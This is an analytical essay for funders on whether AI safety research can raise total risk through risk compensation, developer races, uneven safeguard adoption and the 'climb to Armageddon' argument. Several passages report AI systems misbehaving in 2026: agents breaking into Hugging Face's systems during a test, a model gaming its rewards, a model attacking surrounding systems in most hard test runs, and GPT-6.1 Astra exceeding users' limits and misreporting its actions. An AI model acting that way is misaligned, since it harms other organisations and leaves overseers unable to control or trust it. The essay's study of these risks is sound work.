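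In the competition model, a safety breakthrough can raise total risk only if it helps at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice. Trammell finds that risk can rise even without competition, but he also assumes safety work that helps at every level. Few real techniques are likely to meet that condition. Human feedback, for example, becomes less useful when people can no longer judge the answers. Funders should therefore worry more that a grant's benefit will disappear than that the grant will increase risk.

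Safety research can also free up resources. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the computing power needed to monitor its agents at roughly 20% of what the agents themselves use. If a new method cut that to 10%, the same computers could do about 9% more agent work (120 ÷ 110). OpenAI could use the freed computing power for safety, more capable models or both.

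Spending more on both safety and performance doesn't necessarily make a system safer. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the odds that a developer avoids a disaster depend on its computing power for safety and on its performance. In one of their standard cases, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, but safety also gets harder as performance rises. The parameter θ measures how much harder, and nobody knows its value for advanced AI. Suppose the odds of avoiding a disaster start at 4 to 1, or 80%, and the developer quadruples both budgets. Performance doubles, and the odds are multiplied by 2^(1 − θ). The chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 85% if θ is 0.5, but falls to 74% if θ is 1.5.

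### Whether developers are holding back

In all these models, developers compensate for added safety only if danger is making them hold back. In a 2024 reply to Trammell, one commenter denied that developers were holding back. He thought AI companies might stay at nearly full speed until they either succeeded or caused a disaster. If so, they would have no restraint to relax, and safety work would be "purely good". Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time, but he expected this to change once they could build systems that promised enormous benefits but might also cause a catastrophe.

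OpenAI showed some restraint in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and held back its largest planned training run. It described "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that its new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models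 over such concerns.

Anthropic also accepted delays, some before that summer's incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. In the summer it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

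The clearest case came at the end of September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at complex tasks than its predecessor but worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable in explaining what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. OpenAI gave up this finished, more capable product on the same day that Anthropic launched a new model (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*).

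These decisions are good evidence against the view that developers never hold back. They also show how compensation could happen, because in most of these cases the developer stopped holding back once safety work made restraint unnecessary. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place. It cleared GPT-6.1 Astra for release because of its new safeguards, and it plans to train the underlying model further for later versions. Anthropic resumed most of its paused training after building a classifier, a program that detects and blocks attempts to escape.

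Whether resuming work offset the safety gain depends on what OpenAI would have done without the safeguards. If it would have released Astra in September anyway, the safeguards only reduced the risk. If it would have waited another year, they brought a dangerous model into use a year sooner. Outsiders can't tell which it would have done, and OpenAI may not know either.

Suppose a developer's bar for release is a less than 1% chance of causing a disaster, and it releases the most capable system that it believes meets that bar. If research halves the risk at every level of capability, the developer can release a more capable system, which brings the risk back to just under 1%. With a fixed bar, the research therefore makes the public safer only until the more capable system is ready. But OpenAI raised its bar in 2026, after the Hugging Face incident revealed the danger and led the company to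 demand stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

How much developers held back is much less certain than whether they did. Most of the delays lasted weeks, which suggests that concern for safety slowed developers only a little. Competition may explain this. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough for it not to slow down. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit if the industry agreed on a verifiable way to pace development together. A company that wants such an agreement probably feels unable to slow down as much as it would like.

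The companies' motives are also unclear. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI faced a lawsuit that sought to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. An agent that ignores its user's limits is dangerous, but it is also a poor product. If a company holds back mainly to avoid lawsuits or angry customers, its response to safety research will depend on whether the research reduces those problems, and research on extinction may not affect its plans.

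OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in at least one respect. On the hardest tasks from the type of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. But Astra could do much more damage if it did misbehave. Nobody has an estimate of either model's total risk that would show whether the extra safety outweighed the extra capability.

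So the events of 2026 suggest that developers will probably respond to added safety by taking some extra risk, but they are no reason to think that risk will outweigh the safety gained. A funder might reasonably start with the road-safety estimate, that extra risk-taking cancels less than half of the gain, and assume a larger share for research that would help a developer release something it is holding back.

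### Safety work that is hard to offset

Trammell's main advice is to improve the safety of systems that developers will release anyway, but not of the more capable systems they are keeping back. In late 2026, research on why GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority would have been among the easiest work for developers to offset by taking more risk, because that problem was keeping the model off the market. Better monitoring of a model already in use is harder to offset, but developers have good reasons to pay for it themselves, so a grant may only replace their money. Trammell admits that work on systems several years away is less likely to duplicate what a developer would do. He also prefers work that takes developers a long time to exploit, since the public is safer until they do.

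Research that reveals danger can be better still, because it can make a developer more cautious. In the table, correcting the overconfident developer's mistake at S = 2 raises the probability of survival from 22% to 61%, a larger gain than any doubling of safety work produces. The commenter who denied that developers were holding back thought that much technical safety research helps developers agree on the risk, which makes the most optimistic of them less likely to press ahead alone. The same reasoning applies to tests of finished models, but a test can also reassure a developer that was too worried and make it less cautious.

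Overselling a safety method is dangerous for the same reason. If developers think a method works better than it does, they may add more capability than it can make safe. One of Trammell's readers suggested telling people whenever a project has reduced the risk by less than they believe. Funders can put this into practice by requiring grantees to publish the cases in which their method fails.

The most reliable way to prevent compensation is to limit what developers can do with the added safety. In Trammell's example, if a law kept C at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would increase the chance of survival from 61% to 78%, and raising S to 8 would increase it to 88%. Without the law, the chances were 47% and 69%. A milder measure could reward safe behaviour. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research by Jensen and colleagues, suggests cheaper computing power for companies that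 pass a safety audit, and says this would probably be much better than just changing the price. A foundation can't pass a law or set the price of computing, but it can pay for the research needed to design a workable limit or audit. The chance that a government adopts the result is then another factor in d.

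## Checking how the research affects competition between developers

A company that wants to slow down may keep going because it expects its rivals to keep going. AI risk research can strengthen or weaken that expectation. A published test result may show a company that is behind that it is close enough to win, and a costly safeguard may slow down only the company careful enough to adopt it. But evidence that everyone is in danger can give rivals a reason to slow down together.

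### A race that the winner's safety decides

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions the other teams took.

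A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.4. The laggard's payoff is then about s − 0.4, compared with 0.5 × s if it lets the leader win. These payoffs are equal when s is 0.8, so the leader chooses 0.8 and the probability of disaster is 20%. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by e. At e = 1, its safety falls to 0.4 and the probability of disaster rises to 60%.

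Teams that know less about each other behave differently. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). The table gives the results for all three cases, where x is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

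| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster | Holds if μ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | en |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | e |

If μ is larger than that, some winners choose total safety and the formulas change. These are the probabilities of disaster for a few races:

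| Race | No capabilities known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But extra teams reduce the danger when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others. For example, at e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams already know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity and μ.

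The last row shows what could happen if total safety reduced performance by only half as much. The score would then be c − s/2, which ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s. Halving the performance that every team loses to safety therefore has the same effect as doubling μ, and moves the two hostile teams from the first row to the last. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology mostly determines μ, and that the best hope of raising it was to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks gives teams little advantage. They also suggested merging teams and building trust between them. Their model doesn't include a more capable system that teams could move on to, so it leaves out the risk compensation that could offset some of the gain.

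### What rivals learn from published research

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) ÷ (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning if m is 2 and 88% if m is 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

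When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is large but cut safety sharply if it is small. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private if m is below about 6, and more dangerous if m is above that.

The arms races of the 1950s offer an example of each effect. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about Soviet weakness might have prevented that race. Sputnik had the opposite effect, because its launch publicly demonstrated that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites. President Eisenhower had given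 the American satellite programme a low priority, but he hurried it along after the launch, and the first American satellite went up four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they show that both effects can happen but not which is more common.

Much AI risk research produces information of this kind. A capability measurement, for example, shows developers how they compare. It does the most harm if it shows that two of them are nearly level late in the race, and the most good if it corrects a rumour that one is far ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that being behind leads to unsafe choices, which suggests that telling a developer it is behind doesn't always calm it.

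Forecasts affect how decisive the race seems. Early in the Second World War, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once the US government could predict when a bomb would be ready, it greatly increased its spending. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive within two years by a known route could have the same effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against unfounded hype, but accurate forecasts can start a race too. Their example of hype was language models, because surveyed experts thought transformative AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that many people expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade.

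A warning that AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, raises enmity because it makes losing look intolerable. People who give this warning usually want governments to be careful, but *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the same idea among the main assumptions of those who want to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the most competent people.) In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Nobody has shown that AI risk research led to this recommendation, but it is fairly obvious that this kind of warning could encourage a race.

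### The argument from uneven adoption

A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that safety research can backfire by handing the lead to the wrong developers. It has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than developers with less capable AI.
2. Cautious developers improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
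3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones.

Suppose researchers show that AI companies need another safeguard. If no law requires it, only the cautious companies adopt it, and they slow down. Investors then favour the faster companies, whose better models also speed up their research, until the cautious ones have little influence. With less safety research, the cautious companies would have kept their own cheaper checks and could still have competed for the lead. The author proposes spending more on policy work, using money from research budgets if necessary.

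Reckless developers are more dangerous almost by definition, but this premise supports the conclusion less well if developers who are behind can also cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cases where the loser also runs dangerous tests, as happens when a technology develops through many trials. In those cases, a safeguard at a cautious company prevents some accidents whether or not that company leads.

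AI agents now do much of AI engineering, which is some evidence that leads grow by themselves. But the author admits that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Rivals also steal ideas. Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, and Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived.

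The author thinks the weakest premise is that caution slows a developer down, because how much it does so varies a lot. Monitoring adds 20% to the computing OpenAI's agents need, so a rival with the same computers and no monitoring could get 20% more work from its agents. But training on human feedback took few resources and made the product better. The argument therefore applies to research that adds a requirement that takes a lot of resources, and reverses for research that reduces the resources an existing safeguard needs. For example, cutting the monitoring overhead to 10% would halve the rival's advantage.

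Customers might also reward caution. Businesses don't want a supplier that leaks their data, and a public disaster could frighten investors away. The author replies that the safety businesses pay for may have little to do with extinction, and that investors who cared would be funding more safety research. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that some dangerous behaviour is also bad for business. But the post cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which prevents federal contractors from using its products, as a drawback of caution. Neither case shows how much revenue a company gains or loses overall by being careful.

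Anthropic is also the best test of the premise about adoption. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's main rivals soon published comparable policies, so adoption was less uneven than the post would predict. GovAI adds that such voluntary policies later served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

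Then, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes its explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive similarly told *TIME* it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a safety roadmap and on risk reports that outsiders may review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. By July Anthropic had revised it four more times.

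Anthropic evidently agreed with the post about what would happen to a company that stopped alone. But according to the post, a cautious company will keep its expensive safeguards and fall behind, and Anthropic gave up the commitment so that it wouldn't fall behind. If cautious companies generally do this, there is a limit to how much research can slow them down, and so to the harm from uneven adoption. The benefit is also limited, because safeguards don't protect anyone once companies abandon them.

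### How shared evidence of danger could produce restraint

The opposite argument is that developers race because they underestimate the danger or think their rivals do, and research can correct both mistakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The middle column of the table shows their payoffs for one side. The right-hand column subtracts 1.5, an invented figure, from both sides' payoffs whenever either side races, to represent the added risk of catastrophe.

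| What the two sides do | Payoff on the racing view | Payoff if any race costs both sides 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 2.5 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |

In the middle column, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In the right-hand column, it is better only if the other side races, so each side does best by copying the other. Only the order of the numbers matters. The example shows how research on the danger could change a government's best choice, but only if the government believes the research and believes that its rival does too.

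Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that deterrence and cooperation can change what the opponent does. They also doubt that the winner of a race would dominate everyone else. If they are right, the middle column hides the danger and also exaggerates the reward for racing alone. The dangers they list include losing control of the AI and a preventive war, in which a country attacks because it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

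Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when companies interested only in profit would slow down without any law. In their model, two firms can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g between the two. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits. In the simplest version the danger is a constant rate λ. Let G be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race. Starting level with safety research, both firms do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if

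λ ≥ (1 − g) × G.

If profits grow by 20% a year and g is 0.5, both firms prefer the slower pace once the risk of disaster is at least 10% a year. If faster safety research raises g to 0.75, a risk of 5% a year is enough. But a firm that prefers the slower pace will hold back only if it also expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself. Even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

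This is nearly the reverse of the uneven-adoption argument, and the two differ mainly in one assumption. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms share a single level of safety, while the forum post assumes that one company pays for safeguards and another ignores them. Real research produces both kinds of safety. Understanding why models deceive people may help every developer that reads the paper, but an expensive monitoring system helps only the developers that run it.

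In the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows its rival's capability knows how much safety it must give up to win. When firms can keep adjusting their speed, as in this model, the same knowledge lets each firm check that the other is holding back. If one firm kept to half speed while its rival secretly raced for six months, the rival would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Racing in secret becomes more tempting the longer firms can hide their internal models, so outside tests of unreleased models could help sustain a slowdown.

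In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to slow capability growth so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter that year, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for such a slowdown. Anthropic had given up its promise to stop alone seven months before Amodei asked everyone to slow down together, so his position fits the table's right-hand column.

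These appeals are some evidence that a shared belief in the danger can make rivals want restraint. Research may not have done much to prompt them, because Amodei's essay also followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Not every developer was calling for restraint, either. In August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

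The US government refused to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers to winning. They think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American policy could provoke the race it is supposed to win. American companies can still choose to slow down, but the government's refusal removes the simplest way to make reckless companies do the same. It also shows that convincing AI developers isn't enough if their government sees AI as a contest between nations.

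### Why small differences can reverse the effect

Suppose a cautious and a reckless developer are equally likely to lead. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if the cautious one leads and 20% if the reckless one does, so the overall probability is 15%. A new safeguard then cuts the 10% to 8% but slows the cautious developer down. The table shows the new overall probability, with and without a slight improvement at the reckless developer.

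| Chance that the cautious developer leads | Reckless developer ignores the safeguard | Reckless developer's risk falls from 20% to 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 13.5% |
| 45% | 14.6% | 14.05% |
| 40% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| 35% | 15.8% | 15.15% |

If the cautious developer's chance of leading falls to 40%, the safeguard raises the total risk unless the reckless developer adopts even a small part of it, in which case the total risk falls. The forum post's author accepts that partial adoption could reverse the argument, but thinks financial pressure makes it unlikely.

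A much smaller shift can cancel the benefit of a single grant. With the original risks of 10% and 20%, a grant that would otherwise lower the risk by one in a million does no good if it also raises the reckless developer's chance of leading by one in 100,000. Nobody can estimate that chance anywhere near that precisely.

The size of the lead matters as well as who has it. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), an unfinished student draft, adds economic growth to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In one example, a big enough lead allows the leader to choose the best level of risk for society, and the chance of survival is 67%. With half that lead, it is 25%. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk if enmity is low and raises it if enmity is high, presumably because a developer desperate to catch up will accept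 almost any risk.

Firms' beliefs about the danger can change the result just as easily. In the example with a threshold of 10% a year, a firm that estimates the danger at 12% would prefer that both slow down, while one that estimates it at 8% would prefer that both race. Research that persuades only the first firm slows down the more careful competitor. The same research could lead both to slow down if the second firm trusted it slightly more.

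The effect on competition also depends on what the research shows about the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that in its basic model, where stopping removes the risk, more danger shortens the race. But if existing AI stays dangerous after development stops, a uniformly higher risk lengthens the race, because firms have less of a future to protect. In that case, firms stop when there is evidence that the next step is more dangerous than the last. A report that AI is already very dangerous might therefore do less good than a more modest one about how fast the danger is growing.

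### What to ask about who will adopt the result

An applicant who expects developers to use a safeguard should be able to name those developers, including at least one that isn't known for caution. The funder can ask engineers at that company what would stop them from using the safeguard. They are likely to mention computing power, delays or annoyed customers, all of which the applicant can measure. A safeguard that adds 1% to costs is much more likely to spread than one that adds 20%, and it does less damage to the developers who adopt it if their competitors don't.

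If only careful developers will adopt a safeguard, the funder should ask how to make it binding on the others. Researchers can write a standard precise enough for a regulator to copy, or design a test that lets companies check each other's compliance, so that each can agree to adopt the safeguard if its rivals do. Work on that agreement may be worth more than further work on the safeguard.

For forecasts and capability tests, the funder should ask what a developer in second place would do after reading them. Testers can often report that a model has crossed a danger threshold without ranking it against its rivals. They can also brief all the main developers at once, so that none has to slow down because of evidence the others haven't seen. Claims about decisive advantage need particular care. An applicant who plans to publish one should explain why a government would see it as a reason to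 negotiate rather than to hurry.

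## Checking whether preventing small failures makes the first failure worse

Safety research usually aims to prevent accidents. If it succeeds while AI systems are still weak, the first serious accident may come later, when the systems can do far more damage. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), argues that this can make safety measures worse than useless. The argument requires only that AI systems keep getting more powerful until something goes wrong, not that developers take more risk because they feel safer.

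### The climber and the chalk

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she may then fall from a height that kills her, when otherwise she would only break a few bones.

The version for AI has four premises:

1. AI is certain to have a safety failure at some point.
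2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

By premise 3, safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure. By premise 2, this makes the expected outcome worse, so premise 4 rules the measures out. The argument still holds if luck makes a particular failure better or worse, as long as failures of more powerful AI are worse on average. It doesn't apply to every kind of safety. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

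Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Such an event is easier to believe in than human extinction, which makes premise 1 more plausible. But it also means that even the "small" first failure would be a disaster, far worse than any of the AI break-ins of 2026.

The argument also stops applying above some height. If a fall from 100 feet is certain to kill the climber, chalk can't make the outcome worse once she is higher than that. Once an AI system could kill everyone, preventing its failure can't lead to a larger death toll later. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this limit but suggest that AI might do something worse than kill everyone, such as enslave and torture people. For a funder concerned with extinction, the argument counts mainly against making weaker systems safer.

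### Three ways to resist the argument

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups.

| Reply | Main idea | Premise it denies, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Safety can improve faster than danger grows | 1 |
| Mitigation | People can limit the damage when AI fails | 2 |
| Holism | The first failure is only part of what matters | 3 |

Optimists have to show that safety can stay ahead of AI's dangers indefinitely, not just that safety measures make disasters rarer, because a rarer disaster also tends to come later, when AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it can. One is that every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules or devices, which they call bottlenecks. That is true, but several fallible checks together can be much more reliable than any one of them. Three independent checks that each miss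 1% of dangers would together miss one in a million. Real checks share weaknesses, so they would miss more.

Another reason is that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. But avoiding failure forever doesn't require perfect safety at the start. If the chance of a failure is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 300 years is about 5%. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the chance of never having one is 82%. So failure is nearly certain if the yearly risk stays level or rises, but not if it falls quickly enough.

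Cappelen and colleagues also expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, so even if safety is stronger on average, a single lapse is enough for a disaster. This is their best answer to optimism because AI systems gain new abilities in steps, and protection against each new ability may arrive late. It is less convincing if developers can wait for safety to catch up before taking the next step.

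Two of the three philosophers now seem less sure that safety will fail, at least when it comes to extinction. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe several ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In their replies to critics, they say that the obstacles they describe make people less likely to succeed in giving AI suitable goals, but don't prove that people will fail.

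In the original paper, Cappelen and colleagues also reject a version of Pascal's wager, which holds that safety measures deserve support even if they will almost certainly fail, because any chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe is worth taking. They compare this to aiming at a tiny bullseye surrounded by hazards, where a small chance of hitting it doesn't justify the throw if a miss does more harm than not throwing.

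Mitigation means limiting the damage, for example by putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation has bottlenecks too, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it, just as removing a ripple from a pond is harder than making one. They add that mitigation may change when failures happen. Suppose damage grows with the square of time. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average (the mean of 25 and 225), although the average date is still year 10.

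This shows that mitigation could backfire, but not that it usually does. A stockpile of vaccines has little effect on when an AI system fails, and Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures like this unless they speed up AI development. They also concede that handles on the cliff might be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell. Many safety measures resemble handles more than chalk. For example, restricting what an AI agent can access prevents some failures and limits the damage from others.

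Holists say that the paper pays too much attention to the first failure. Some think AI's benefits would outweigh even a final catastrophe, but that view doesn't help a funder trying to prevent one. Others think people would learn more from a later, larger failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This answer is weak because the climbs aren't separate if people learn from each fall. Cappelen and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive argument against someone who thinks a small failure would teach people nothing, while a large one would end climbing forever.

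The most important objection comes from an example in the paper. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack much larger but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. This is a problem for premise 2, not premise 3 as the paper classifies it, because the first attack really is larger but the outcome is still better overall.

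Cappelen and colleagues reply that the destruction of the village might lead people to protect the town. If its destruction had more than about a 0.5% chance of saving both the town and the city, saving the village would, on average, lead to more deaths than it prevented (0.5% of 430,000 lives is 2,150). So the argument depends more on whether people would respond to the first failure than on how bad that failure is.

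### Safe enough to sell

Preventing small failures can also remove a reason not to release a system. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby. If research fixes the failures that customers can see but leaves a rarer and more dangerous flaw, the robot sells well and every unit sold has the flaw.

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if a developer releases it. Its visible failures keep the chance of release at 10%, so the overall risk is 0.5%. If a repair raises the chance of release to 90% without reducing the hidden danger, the overall risk rises to 4.5%. To lower the overall risk, the repair must also cut the chance of catastrophe after release by more than a factor of nine, to below about 0.56%.

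Whether preventing small failures can make the first failure worse depends on how small and large failures are related. If they have the same cause, progress on the small ones helps prevent the large ones. The danger is greatest if safety is all or nothing, the problem is very hard and developers think they have solved it. Even a developer that knows the risk may accept too much of it, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Funders have reason to worry, because training with human feedback made chatbots easier to use, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think it leaves the main problems unsolved, including whether a system's goals will carry over to new situations.

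In a LessWrong discussion of the original paper, a commenter who had proposed alignment methods agreed that those methods were vulnerable to the criticism, but pointed out that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method. If developers would release a system anyway, repairing it can only reduce the risk. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that visible failures sometimes prevent a release.

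Someone else in that discussion objected that the paper ignores halting development, the safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky argue for most strongly. A halt doesn't raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, so premise 3 is false for it. This is a good objection to using the argument against all safety work, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible response. But the objection doesn't defend research that makes continued development safer. Governments may also be unwilling to order a halt until an accident has frightened them.

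### Comparing prevention with a warning

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call their example of this problem the Crucial Scenario. A safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody stops AI development, and a later system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

Let q be the chance that a safety measure prevents the catastrophe for good, and let e be the chance that an early, small failure would have led people to prevent it. Let H be the harm from the catastrophe and h the harm from the early failure. Suppose the measure is certain to prevent the early failure, and that the catastrophe will happen unless something stops it. The expected harm is then

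(1 − q) × H with the measure, and

h + (1 − e) × H without it.

The measure helps if q is greater than e − h/H. When the early failure is small compared with the catastrophe, h/H is close to zero, so the measure helps roughly when q exceeds e. If q is 20% and e is 5%, the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe from 95% to 80%. If q is 2% and e is 10%, it raises the probability from 90% to 98%. If the catastrophe isn't otherwise certain, the effects of q and e shrink in the same proportion, so the result still depends mainly on which is larger.

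The formula overstates the measure's harm because it assumes that people get only one warning. Suppose there would be five small failures, each with an independent 10% chance of leading people to prevent the catastrophe. Preventing one of these failures lowers the chance that at least one leads people to prevent the catastrophe from 41% to 34%, a loss of about 7 percentage points instead of 10. A medium-sized disaster may also come before the catastrophe. If the chance of one is 50%, and the chance that people would respond to it effectively is 30%, it provides a 15% chance of prevention, which is more than the 10% lost with a small failure, even if q is zero.

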